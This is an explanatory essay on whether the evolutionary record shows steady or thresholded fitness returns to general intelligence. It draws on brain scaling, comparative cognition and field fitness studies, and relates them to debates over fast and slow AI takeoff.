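# Does the Evolutionary Record Show Steady or Thresholded Returns to General Intelligence?

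## What steady and thresholded returns mean

General intelligence is mental ability that helps across many kinds of task, and its returns are the benefits it brings to the animals that have it. Under steady returns, each increase in intelligence brings a similar or smoothly changing benefit over the whole range, so a slightly cleverer shrew, dog or monkey does slightly better than its rivals. Under thresholded returns, increases bring little benefit until a lineage reaches a certain level, and the benefit then rises sharply.

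Much of the dispute goes back to a comparison between humans and chimpanzees, which share an ancestor that lived some millions of years ago. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013), a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), puts the human brain at around four times the size of the chimpanzee's. The two species' effects on the world differ so much that nobody has a good way to express the gap as a multiple, so Yudkowsky illustrates it by noting that humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. Two endpoints don't show the path between them, so although the gap looks like a threshold, where a modest change in the brain greatly expanded what humans could do, a long run of equal gains could also have produced it. The comparison is further complicated because humans vastly outnumber chimpanzees, and because Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the two brains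 lies in how they work rather than in their size.

The same comparison appears in arguments about AI. Yudkowsky uses the human case to argue for an abrupt rise in machine intelligence, but Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, considers a gradual rise more likely.

### From brain to ability, from ability to fitness

"Returns" can mean two things. The cognitive return is the gain in mental ability from a larger or better-organised brain, and the fitness return is the gain in survival and reproduction from greater mental ability. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with John von Neumann, who was reputedly one of the cleverest people who ever lived but had only one child.

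Write B for brain size, A for ability and W for fitness. The chain rule of calculus then gives the fitness gain from a small addition to the brain:

dW/dB = (dA/dB) × (dW/dA)

The fitness gained per unit of brain equals the ability gained per unit of brain multiplied by the fitness gained per unit of ability. Suppose ten extra grams of brain raise an animal's score on a memory test by two points, and each point brings half a percent more surviving young. The ten grams then bring one percent more surviving young. If either factor is zero, so is the fitness gain, as when an animal's memory improves but it has nothing useful to remember.

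Either link can weaken on its own, and Yudkowsky gives an example of each. A hunter who already outwits the average deer gains little fitness from outwitting it by a wider margin. For the cognitive return, he imagines meals that each need a hot dog and a bun, where each further hot dog takes more labour than the last. Free buns would not add any meals. Similarly, improving one part of a brain adds little if another part is the bottleneck.

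Brain size is measured in grams and fitness in descendants, but ability has no natural unit. If a tester stretches the top of the scoring scale, the cognitive return there looks larger and the fitness return smaller, but their product doesn't change. Whether fitness rose steadily with brain size therefore doesn't depend on the test, although how much of the pattern comes from each link, brain size to ability or ability to fitness, does.

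### Three shapes, and two places for a threshold

Steady, diminishing and thresholded returns all describe the marginal return, which is the gain from the next small increase in general intelligence, not the total gain so far. If returns are steady, in the simplest case the tenth increase brings as much as the first. If they diminish, it brings less, but a smooth decline still counts as steady in the broad sense used here. If they are thresholded, the tenth increase may bring many times what the first nine did.

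The units matter for brains too. If every doubling of brain size brought the same gain, the gain per gram would keep falling as brains grew. A change of units can create or hide a gentle bend more easily than it can a sharp threshold.

A threshold can occur in either link, between brain and ability or between ability and payoff. Suppose a bird hides seeds in autumn and must recover sixty of them to survive the winter. Its memory might improve smoothly with the size of the relevant brain region, but going from twenty remembered hiding places to forty, or even fifty-nine, would be useless because the bird would still starve. Here only the payoff has a threshold. If instead each seed found were worth the same to the bird, but its memory stayed poor until some circuit was complete and then jumped, the threshold would be in ability. Both birds would show the same relation between brain and survival,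 and only a test of memory could tell them apart.

Real payoffs are probably less abrupt than the first bird's, because winters vary. If a bird needs forty seeds to survive a mild winter and eighty to survive a hard one, a bird that remembers fifty will survive some winters that would kill a bird that remembers thirty. Averaged over many years and individuals, the payoff rises gradually with memory. A threshold remains after this averaging only if there is a reason for it, such as a skill that is worthless in every environment until it is nearly complete.

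### Where a brain stops growing

Brain tissue takes a lot of energy to grow and run, so a larger brain has to add more fitness than it takes away. Brains stop growing at the size where the fitness gained from a little more growth equals the fitness lost. Yudkowsky applies the same condition to energy budgets, saying that in a species near equilibrium, one more unit of energy should add about as much fitness in the brain as in the immune system. If it added more in the immune system, selection would shift energy there until the difference was gone.

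The condition limits what nearly all the evidence from living animals can show. If a mouse and a chimpanzee are both at equilibrium, the next gram of brain would add as much fitness as it takes away in each species, even though one brain is hundreds of times larger than the other. This holds whether the returns to ability are steady or thresholded. Living species therefore show only where gains and losses balance, not the whole curve of returns. If only the losses differed between species, a biologist could trace the curve of gains from one species to the next, but in real mammals the gains differ as well.

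*The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates* (Heldstab, Isler and colleagues, 2022), a wide review of the field, argues that differences in how easily species can meet a brain's energy needs explain much of the variation in brain size that differences in benefit cannot. Group-living lemurs face social problems similar to those of monkeys, yet have clearly smaller brains. On this account, the same potential benefit can lead to a larger brain in one lineage but not in another that cannot supply the energy for it. A small brain is therefore weak evidence that more intelligence would have been useless.

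The shape of returns determines what selection can reach. For example, suppose a brain grows in four steps, each with a fitness penalty of 2 units. The benefit is 3 units at every step if returns are steady, but 3, 1, 1 and 8 units at successive steps if they are thresholded.

| Step | Steady: gain | Steady: net total so far | Thresholded: gain | Thresholded: net total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
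| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |

When gains are steady, every step brings a net benefit, so the brain grows through all four. With thresholded gains, growth stops after the first step, even though all four together would give a net benefit of 5, more than the steady case ever yields. Natural selection acts on the variants present in each generation, so a benefit three steps away doesn't affect which of them survive now. Steps two and three form a fitness valley, a series of intermediate forms that do worse than the form before them, though a later form would do better.

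The valley depends on the cost of each step as well as the gains. If the cost falls from 2 to 0.9, the gains of 3, 1, 1 and 8 all exceed it, and the lineage can reach the fourth step without crossing a valley. If the cost rises to 3.5, even the steady gains of 3 are too small to favor the first step. So when one lineage advances much further than its relatives, there are at least two possible explanations. It may have crossed a valley that stopped the others, or its gains may have been steady and its costs lower.

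A valley could leave one trace, a gap between living species. No lineage can stay at the second or third step, because a smaller brain does better at both, so living species should cluster on either side. Humans and chimpanzees are separated by a gap, but the extinction of everything in between would also produce one.

### Brain size relative to body size

Large animals have large brains, partly because they have large bodies to run. Biologists therefore often use relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain size with what is expected for its body size. Encephalisation is an increase in relative brain size. The traditional expectation comes from a power law, *y* = *ax*^*b*, where *y* is brain mass, *x* is body mass, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers estimate from many species. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line, and an animal's relative brain size is its distance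 above or below the line. The encephalisation quotient is the ratio of actual to predicted brain mass, so a value of 1 means the brain is as heavy as predicted. *Modified formulas for calculation of encephalization* gives values of 0.6 for sheep, 1.2 for dogs, 2.2 to 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.3 to 7.7 for humans.

These figures depend on which line is used. For decades biologists disputed whether *b* should be 0.67, the value expected if brains scaled with the body's surface, or 0.75, the value the brain's energy use would suggest. *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size* (Venditti, Baker and Barton, 2024) fitted data on 1,504 mammals and found that the relation is a curve even on logarithmic axes, flattening as bodies get larger. The same team extended the result to 4,679 species, from insects to whales, in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*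 (2025). For their sperm whale, the straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms and the curve about 7. The real brain weighs about 7.8 kilograms, about a third less than the line predicts and a tenth more than the curve predicts.

A good measure of relative brain size may still be a poor measure of ability. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* notes that the quotient fails to match the relative abilities of capuchin monkeys and gorillas. Cauchoix and Chaine (2016), in *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, note that food-storing songbirds do not differ from other songbirds in whole brain size, but do differ in parts of the hippocampus, a region involved in spatial memory, and in some kinds of spatial memory. A study that measures only whole brains would miss this kind of cognitive return.

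### Comparing species that share ancestors

When a biologist finds that species with larger brains also live in larger groups, the number of species in the sample can badly overstate the strength of the finding. Felsenstein (1985) explains why in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*. If one of two ancient species has both the larger brain and the larger body, and each species gives rise to a hundred near-identical descendants, a researcher who samples fifty of the two hundred will probably find a convincing correlation between brain and body size. But the sample contains only two independent cases, and a line can be drawn through any two points. In a simulated example with forty species in two clusters, Felsenstein found an apparently significant relation, although the data were equivalent to a number of independent points closer to three than to forty.

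Phylogenetic comparative methods are statistical methods that compare species while accounting for their shared ancestry. Felsenstein's version analyzes differences between species, called independent contrasts. Two sister species have diverged only since their own split, so the difference between them is independent of changes elsewhere on the tree. The researcher scales this difference for the time available, replaces the pair with an estimate for their ancestor, and repeats the procedure down the tree. A tree of *n* species yields *n* − 1 contrasts. The researcher then tests whether contrasts in brain size correlate with contrasts in group size, diet, or another trait of interest. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019) note in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology* that the method needs a detailed family tree with branch lengths and assumes that traits change by a kind of random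 walk.

Comparing thousands of mammals can help establish how brains usually change, but only one lineage reached a human level of ability, and no comparative method can add more cases. Comparative studies are also correlational, and they rely on present conditions to infer past pressures. Cauchoix and Chaine contrast these studies with what they call the fitness approach, in which researchers test individual animals and then record how many young the animals raise or how long they live. This approach comes much closer to measuring the fitness return itself, but it covers few species and assumes that selection today resembles the selection that shaped the animal.

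### Fast and slow takeoff

In writing on AI, takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how abrupt it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the terms by duration, with a slow takeoff lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano proposed a test based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes both Bostrom's definitions and Christiano's test.

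"Slow" is relative here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year. The recent world average is around 3 percent, at which doubling takes more than two decades. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow could easily be moderate by Bostrom's definition. Other measures don't use economic output. For example, Open Philanthropy's report on takeoff speeds measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

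Christiano's test measures payoff, so AI systems could improve by even steps for years and still produce a fast takeoff by his definition if they added little to world output until they could do nearly everything a person does. Until then, they would be like the bird that remembers fifty-nine seeds, with more ability but little payoff from it.

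## Cognitive tests across species

Measuring the cognitive return directly requires a task that very different animals can attempt. MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two such tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds, most of them primates. In the cylinder task, an animal first learns to take food from an opaque tube open at both ends. The tester then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal passes if it goes round to an opening instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall. In the A-not-B task, the animal finds food in one place several times, watches the tester move the food elsewhere, and fails if it then searches the old place.

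Species with larger brains did better on the tests, and absolute brain volume predicted scores better than relative brain size did. This counts against the idea that larger brains brought no extra ability until humans evolved. It doesn't show that ability rose smoothly, because a regression line would also slope upward if ability rose in steps.

A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, breaks the A-not-B scores down by group. With three cups, an animal that guesses finds the food a third of the time. Fourteen species of monkeys and apes, taken together, clearly beat that rate. No other group did, including six species of prosimians (lemurs and their relatives), three birds and one rodent. Brain size also correlated with the ability to hold back a response among monkeys and apes, but not among other mammals. At face value, these results suggest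 a threshold in ability between lemurs and monkeys, far below humans. But the samples outside the monkeys and apes are tiny, and a small group can fail to beat chance and still have some of the ability.

In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, all three bird species did as well as great apes on the cylinder task. Yet crows and their relatives have brains of 6 to 15 grams, while the largest great-ape brains weigh 500 to 600 grams, according to Mahon (2024) in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Great tits, which are smaller still, passed about 80 percent of trials in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*. Within the birds, absolute brain size does predict scores, according to Chappell (2016) in *Bird brains*. Brain size may therefore track ability among related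 animals, while the amount of ability per gram of brain differs between groups.

Or the task may be a poor one. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation*, gave the cylinder to four species of parrot, birds that solve hard problems in other tests. The parrots did much worse than the crows and improved markedly with practice. *The comparative science of “self-control”* argues more broadly that the two tasks don't reveal much about the evolution of self-control. In the stricter sense, self-control means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, which is much more demanding than not bumping into a tube.

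### Absolute or relative size

A single task can favour one species for an irrelevant reason, such as better eyesight or a stronger liking for the food. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, tried to avoid this problem by pooling published experiments on 24 genera of primates. They sorted the experiments into nine kinds of problem and ranked the genera within each of 30 procedures. In one procedure, seven chimpanzees and 16 macaques had to work food off a bent wire, sometimes by first pushing the food away from themselves, and the chimpanzees did better on every type of wire. Across the procedures, some genera did better overall, with the great apes ahead of the rest, and no genus excelled only at particular kinds of problem.

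Deaner and a partly different team (2007) then compared eight measures of brain size as predictors of that overall performance. Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!* reports that the size of the whole brain and the size of the neocortex, its folded outer layer, both predicted it well, while measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner warned against taking this too literally, because the sample had few species and elephants and whales have larger brains than humans. Some correction for the work of running a large body is probably necessary, but Deaner thinks a complete correction is almost certainly a mistake.

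The result for carnivores was the opposite. Between 2007 and 2009, zoologists gave steel-mesh puzzle boxes to 140 animals from 39 species in nine North American zoos. Each box held the animal's favourite food behind a door with a simple sliding bolt. Forty-nine animals opened the box, including nine of the 13 bears but none of the five mongooses. Species with larger brains for their body mass were more likely to succeed, while absolute brain size alone was not a significant predictor. Species with larger bodies did worse. This was one task, with between one and nine animals per species, so it can't overturn the primate result, but it makes absolute brain size hard to treat as a general rule.

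The choice of brain-size measure matters to the dispute over thresholds because it affects where humans rank. By absolute size, humans rank well behind elephants, whose brains reach 6 kilograms, though no one has shown that elephants are cleverer. By relative size, humans rank first, with some dolphins not far behind. A jump in ability at the human end could therefore appear when ability is plotted against one measure but not the other. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* argues that neither measure is enough alone. If two animals have equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more spare capacity.

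### Reports from the wild

In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) compared species using published reports of behaviour instead of laboratory tasks. They searched more than 4,000 articles, published over 75 years, for reports of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools or extracting hidden food. They added published records of deception and corrected the counts for how much each species had been studied. Across 62 species, correlations between pairs of the five measures ranged from 0.51 to 0.74. A single component, the weighted sum of the measures that captures the most variation, accounted for 65 percent of it.

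The average score on that component is much higher for apes than for the other primate groups. In units of the standard deviation across species, prosimians averaged −0.48, New World monkeys −0.26, Old World monkeys −0.02 and apes, excluding humans, 1.55. The first three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. But the ape average is uncertain, with a standard error of 0.65, and the groups overlap a good deal. Capuchins, baboons and macaques also scored high, and the simplest reading of the family tree is that high general ability evolved four separate times, once in each of these lineages and once in the apes. That would count against any account in which ability rises only after one rare breakthrough.

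The component also correlated with brain size. Neocortex volume accounted for 55 percent of the variation between species in the raw comparison, but 19 percent when Reader and colleagues used independent contrasts to allow for shared ancestry. Observers might report more clever behaviour from animals they already think clever, so it is reassuring that the scores agreed moderately well with the laboratory rankings of Deaner's team. Excluding the great apes, which such a bias would be most likely to favour, made little difference to the results.

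### Do animals have general intelligence?

Psychologists infer general intelligence in people from differences between individuals, so a component that runs across species is not quite the same thing. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a common factor, called *g*, accounts for around 40 percent of the variation in scores. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed similar tests of animals and judged that the results from rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence. They also insisted that a statistical factor needs independent checks before anyone equates it with reasoning. By then, researchers had begun such checks in rodents but had done strikingly little in primates.

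The alternative to general intelligence is a mind built from specialised parts. A digger wasp interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva and prey has to restart the whole sequence. Natural selection can produce a fixed routine like this for a problem that recurs every generation. Burkart and colleagues argue that general intelligence looks harder to evolve because it needs energy-intensive brain tissue and slow learning, and leads less reliably to useful behaviour. If so, the first small amounts might bring little net fitness benefit, as a threshold would require. Burkart and colleagues propose that young animals learn useful skills from others, so general ability brings a net benefit sooner than it would for an animal learning alone.

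Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of tests and found an average of 0.185, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, one test score typically accounts for about 3 percent (0.185 squared) of the variation in another. This is weak support for a common factor, and it seems to conflict with the many animal studies that report a factor about as large as the human one.

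Much of the clash comes from arithmetic. If every pair among *k* tests correlates at *r*, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

In *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (2024), wild Western Australian magpies took four tests, and the first component accounted for 41 percent of the variance in their scores. It would account for 25 percent even if the tests were unrelated. An average correlation of about 0.22 is enough to produce 41 percent with four tests, whereas ten tests would need about 0.35, so similar percentages from batteries of different lengths don't imply equally strong general factors. None of the correlations between pairs of physical tasks was significant, and the magpies' score for finding food by watching another bird didn't load on the component at all.

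The low average correlation may also understate how closely the underlying abilities are related. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species and found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28, where 1 would mean that an animal's score never changed relative to the others. Two tests that noisy can't correlate strongly even if they measure exactly the same ability. At a repeatability of 0.28, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.28, so an observed 0.185 could be consistent with a substantial common factor. That factor could equally be something non-cognitive that affects all the tests, such as hunger or boldness.

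*Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (2024) adds pigeons to the species with evidence of a general factor, which already included mice. Song sparrows' test results, however, needed two factors. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* reports a common factor in cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. Animals well below the human level therefore seem likely to have some general ability, though its size remains very uncertain. The much higher correlations across species don't settle the matter, because a larger brain could improve several separate abilities at once.

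### Children and apes

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same battery of cognitive tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks involved space, quantity and cause, and one required following a reward as the tester moved it between cups. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, using signals such as pointing, and working out what another individual intended. Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 percent on the physical tasks, and orangutans 59 percent. On the social tasks the children averaged 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The gap was widest in social learning, where children readily copied a demonstrated solution and the apes seldom did.

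The physical scores are surprising if cognitive ability depends on absolute brain size. Mahon notes that a human brain reaches half its adult size by the end of the first year, which makes it larger than any great ape's. The children therefore had larger brains than the chimpanzees, though still developing ones, but were no better at reasoning about objects. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised, early-developing ability to learn from others, through which they later acquire many of their other cognitive abilities. This would be a sharp change in one ability, without a sudden rise in general intelligence.

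*The lemur baseline* reports that three species of lemur, later given the same battery, did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical tasks overall but matched them on the social ones. Social scores stayed level across a two-hundredfold increase in brain size, from less than 2 grams in the mouse lemur to about 400 in the chimpanzee, and were twice as high in human toddlers. This pattern fits a threshold very well, but a human ran the tests and gave the social signals, so only the children were interpreting signals from their own species. The level scores may show only that lemurs and chimpanzees are about equally bad at understanding people.

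### Neurons and a difference in kind

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tried to explain what sets humans apart by counting brain cells. She turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. According to Lefebvre's (2012) summary of the results, the number of neurons in primates rises in proportion to brain mass, so a brain ten times heavier has about ten times as many neurons. Rodent neurons get larger and sparser as brains grow, so a rodent brain must be roughly 35 times heavier to have ten times as many. This difference in scaling may explain why gorillas and oxen behave so differently even though both can have brains of about 500 grams.

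The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, close to the number expected for a primate brain of its mass. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. Herculano-Houzel estimates that chimpanzees have six billion cortical neurons and that gorillas and orangutans have nine billion. An African elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and fewer than six billion are in the cortex. Birds pack their neurons tightly. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) found that the forebrains of large parrots and crows hold as many neurons as those of monkeys with much heavier brains. Neuron counts explain the crows' success with the cylinder better than brain weight does, but they don't explain the parrots' failure.

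On these counts the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. Mahon adds that its frontal cortex is about as large as expected for a great ape with a brain that size, and that mammals share much of their cortical circuitry. A sudden change in the brain's makeup is therefore unlikely, though what the brain can do could still have changed suddenly.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's Mistake* that there was such a change. They accept that human and animal brains are biologically continuous but hold that the minds differ in kind. They say that many animals can respond to relations they perceive, such as two objects looking alike, but only humans can set aside how things look and reason about the roles they play, as when someone sees that a lock is to a door what a password is to an account. Their argument depends on finding simpler explanations for animals' apparent successes.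 For example, pigeons and baboons can learn to sort displays of identical icons from displays of different ones, which looks like a concept of sameness. A person with that concept needs only two icons, but the animals' performance falls when the displays shrink from sixteen icons to a few, as it would if they were judging how varied the display looked.

This shows that a high score can come from a lesser ability, which is a good reason to distrust smooth curves drawn through pass rates. It is weaker evidence of a single leap, because no one can test the hominins between the common ancestor and living people, who might have managed role-based reasoning with two objects before they managed it with five. Reader and colleagues allow for both views, suggesting that humans may share general processes with other primates but owe much of their level of intelligence to language or some other uniquely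 human capacity.

### How a scale can create a jump

Field reports and cognitive tests can both miss differences in ability. Rooks use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, so a count of field reports would leave this out. In 16 of the 39 carnivore species, no animal opened the puzzle box, and this floor effect gave a species that nearly managed it the same score as one that had no idea how. The cylinder task has a ceiling effect for ravens and chimpanzees, which both score too close to perfect for it to show which is better. Rankings like those of Deaner and colleagues don't show how large the gaps between species are.

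Even a well-made test can make steady gains look like a threshold. Suppose each doubling of brain size multiplies the odds of passing a task by nine. Over four doublings, the pass rate goes from about 1 percent to 10, 50, 90 and 99. It rises about 9 points in the first and last doublings, but 40 points in each of the middle two. On a harder task, the steepest rise occurs at larger brain sizes. Testers who want to know what makes humans special choose tasks that people find easy and apes find hard, and that choice alone can put the steepest part of the curve between apes and humans.

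## Whether cleverer animals survive and reproduce better

Since about 2009, biologists have studied whether individual animals that do better on cognitive tests also survive and reproduce better, which Cauchoix and Chaine call the fitness approach. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, gathered 45 such studies of 26 species, which reported 211 relationships between a measure of cognition and a measure of survival or reproduction. Of these, 149 (71 percent) were not statistically significant. In 48, animals with better scores survived or reproduced better, and in 14 they did worse.

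If cognition had no effect on fitness, about ten of 211 tests would still reach significance at the usual 5 percent level, five in each direction, which is far fewer than the 48 links reported. But the published results probably overstate the effect. Journals have been less willing to accept studies that find nothing, and none of the researchers had registered an analysis plan in advance, which would have kept them from searching their data for a subgroup in which a link happened to appear. Most of the significant links held only under some restriction, such as in one sex or age class. Large studies were also less likely than small ones to report a link. A modest but real benefit should produce the opposite pattern, because large samples are better at detecting small effects.

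Madden and colleagues distinguished narrow skills, such as short-term spatial memory, from broad ones, such as problem solving, and from composite scores meant to capture general ability. After allowing for sample size and other differences between studies, they estimated a 34 percent chance of a significant link for broad abilities and a 9 percent chance for narrow ones. The results for general ability are unclear because only 17 of the 211 relationships involved it. Most of the relationships (153) were in birds, and only 35 were in mammals.

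Links between cognition and survival were much more likely than links between cognition and reproduction, at 43 percent against 9 percent. This difference may reflect measurement more than biology. The best measures of reproduction counted the young from a single year, although most of these animals breed for several years. In female baboons, how long they breed accounts for half of the variation in lifetime fitness, according to *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* (Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues, 2025). Most studies of cognition and fitness last two or three years, so they could easily miss a benefit that appears only in a rare drought or an unusually hard winter.

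The most complete case that Sol and colleagues describe is the mountain chickadee, a small North American songbird that relies in winter on food it has hidden. Birds that do better on tests of spatial memory are more likely to survive until spring. Populations whose winters differ in severity also differ in spatial memory. The difference persists when researchers raise chicks from each population under identical conditions, so it is probably genetic. This is good evidence that selection can improve a mental ability by small steps. But spatial memory is a specialised ability, and the chickadee has an unusually strong need for it.

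In other birds, an overall benefit is harder to find. Female great tits that could solve a test problem laid larger clutches but were also more likely to desert their nests, which left little or no overall advantage. Male toutouwai, a robin from New Zealand, with better spatial memory raised more young per nesting attempt, but not more over the whole season. Among pheasants that researchers tested as chicks and then released, those that were slower to unlearn an old association survived better. Sol and colleagues suggest that these birds may have formed stronger associations to begin with, in which case their poor test scores would reflect a useful ability.

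Even a real benefit changes a population only if offspring inherit some of the ability. Biologists express this in the breeder's equation:

*R* = *h*² × *S*

Here *S* is how far the animals that breed exceed the population average, *h*² is the heritability (the share of the variation due to inherited genetic differences), and *R* is the change in the next generation's average. If breeding birds score 5 points above average on a memory test and the heritability is 0.3, their offspring will average 1.5 points more than the previous generation. If the heritability is zero, the average won't change, however strongly selection favours good memories. Spatial memory is highly heritable in mountain chickadees, but researchers found no significant heritability for learning in Australian magpies or toutouwai. Noisy tests lower the estimate, so we can't tell from these results how quickly cognition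 could evolve in these birds.

### Mouse lemurs in the wild

The best evidence from a wild primate comes from the grey mouse lemur, which weighs about 56 grams and has one of the smallest brains of any primate. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, studied 198 of them in a forest in western Madagascar. They trapped the lemurs with banana and kept each one for up to three nights at a time. The lemurs had to slide open the lids of six small wells, remember which arm of a maze held food, pass the cylinder task, and pull in a strip of plastic with food attached to its far end. The researchers also measured how much each lemur moved about in an unfamiliar arena, as a sign of its tendency to explore. They then released the lemurs, continued trapping regularly, and counted a lemur as dead if it had not been caught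 for more than 161 days.

Scores on the four tests did not correlate positively, so there was no sign of a general factor. Fichtel and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the 147 lemurs that had taken at least three tests. Their survival model also accounted for sex, age, body mass, rainfall, exploration and interest in new objects. A lemur that did one standard deviation worse than average on the tests had about a 36 percent higher risk of dying at any given time (*b* = 0.31, *e*^0.31 ≈ 1.36), with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 76 percent. An extra standard deviation of body mass cut the risk by about 31 percent.

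Exploration cut the risk of dying by about 30 percent, even though the more explorative lemurs tended to do worse on the tests. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that lemurs can do about equally well by being quick and bold or slow and accurate. If so, better cognition is one of at least two ways to live longer, and selection would not simply push the population towards higher scores.

The result is tentative. When the model included the four tests separately, none significantly predicted survival, although problem solving and the cylinder test came close. Problem-solving scores were barely repeatable among the 20 animals retested on that task. Random noise usually hides a link instead of creating one, but illness could create one by making lemurs both do badly on tests and die early. Fichtel and colleagues did not count offspring, and nobody knows how heritable these abilities are.

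Still, an animal near the bottom of the primate range seems to benefit from being slightly better at solving problems. This is hard to reconcile with a strict threshold view, in which extra ability brings no benefit until a lineage approaches the human level. A weaker threshold, with small gains at low levels of ability and much larger ones at higher levels, would fit these results just as well as steady returns.

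The evidence that general intelligence in particular helps animals reproduce is mixed. Fichtel and colleagues note that female Australian magpies with higher general intelligence scores had greater reproductive success, but that these scores did not predict reproductive success in male spotted bowerbirds or in Arabian babblers.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

The lemur study tested whether cognitive ability improves survival. A breeding experiment can change the brain itself and measure the combined effect of the cognitive and fitness returns. Kotrschal's team started with 225 pairs of guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. They let each pair breed, then dissected the parents and weighed their brains. They founded large-brained lines with the young of the 20 percent of pairs whose brains were largest for their body length, and small-brained lines with the young of the 20 percent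 whose brains were smallest. After two generations, brains were 9 percent larger in the large-brained lines than in the small-brained lines, and in a sample of third-generation males the difference was 13.8 percent. The large-brained fish also did better on cognitive tests.

For *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (2015), Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues put 800 of these guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type. After several weeks they added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream. Thirteen weeks later, 50.2 percent of the large-brained females were still alive, compared with 43.6 percent of the small-brained ones, which made the large-brained females about 15 percent more likely to survive. Males showed no real difference, with 38.3 percent of the large-brained and 40.0 percent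 of the small-brained fish surviving. Large-brained males are more colourful, and Kotrschal and colleagues think this may have cancelled any advantage in avoiding the cichlid by making them easier for it to see.

Because the breeders controlled brain size, the result can't be due to healthy fish happening to have both larger brains and longer lives. But selection also changed other traits. The large-brained lines explored more and had a weaker hormonal response to stress, and either trait might help a guppy survive near a predator. The experiment also had no line of intermediate brain size, so it can't show whether the returns are steady or thresholded.

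In earlier work with the same lines, the large-brained guppies produced about 15 percent fewer offspring. A very rough estimate for females multiplies the survival advantage by the reduction in offspring, which gives 1.15 × 0.85, or about 0.98, almost no net change. The true figure would depend on how long each fish bred and how dangerous its stream was. But a near balance is about what we would expect if wild guppies' brains were already close to their best size. Kotrschal and colleagues expect large brains to do better where predators are common, and small brains where food is plentiful and predators are few.

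### What a larger brain takes away

Brain tissue uses nearly ten times as much energy per gram as many other tissues, as Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017) report in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*. When food is short, an animal can temporarily reduce the energy supply to many other organs, but not to its brain. A large-brained animal must therefore find more food or use less energy elsewhere. According to the expensive brain hypothesis, such animals often use less energy for growth and reproduction. They develop slowly, start breeding late and have fewer young, although help from fathers or other relatives can lessen these effects.

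A large-brained species that raises fewer young each year has to live longer to leave as many offspring. Suppose a small-brained female raises four young a year for two years, and a large-brained relative raises two a year. The large-brained female needs four breeding years to raise the same eight young. Her longer life only makes up for her slower reproduction, even though it looks like a benefit of intelligence. Any comparison of brain size with lifespan has to account for this difference in reproductive rate.

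### Animals in new places

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains lower animals' risk of death by letting them invent or learn responses to new dangers and shortages that their instincts don't cover. The benefit should therefore be easiest to see when conditions change. People have unintentionally created many tests of this prediction by releasing animals outside their native range.

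Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, collected records of 446 introductions of mammals, of which 343 produced a lasting population. Relative brain size predicted success when they compared species within the same order, such as carnivores with other carnivores, but absolute brain mass did not. The link with relative brain size remained after they accounted for the number of animals released, the range of habitats a species could use, its fecundity, its native range and whether the new home was an island, and allowed for introductions that involved related species or the same region. The number released and the range of habitats also helped to predict success.

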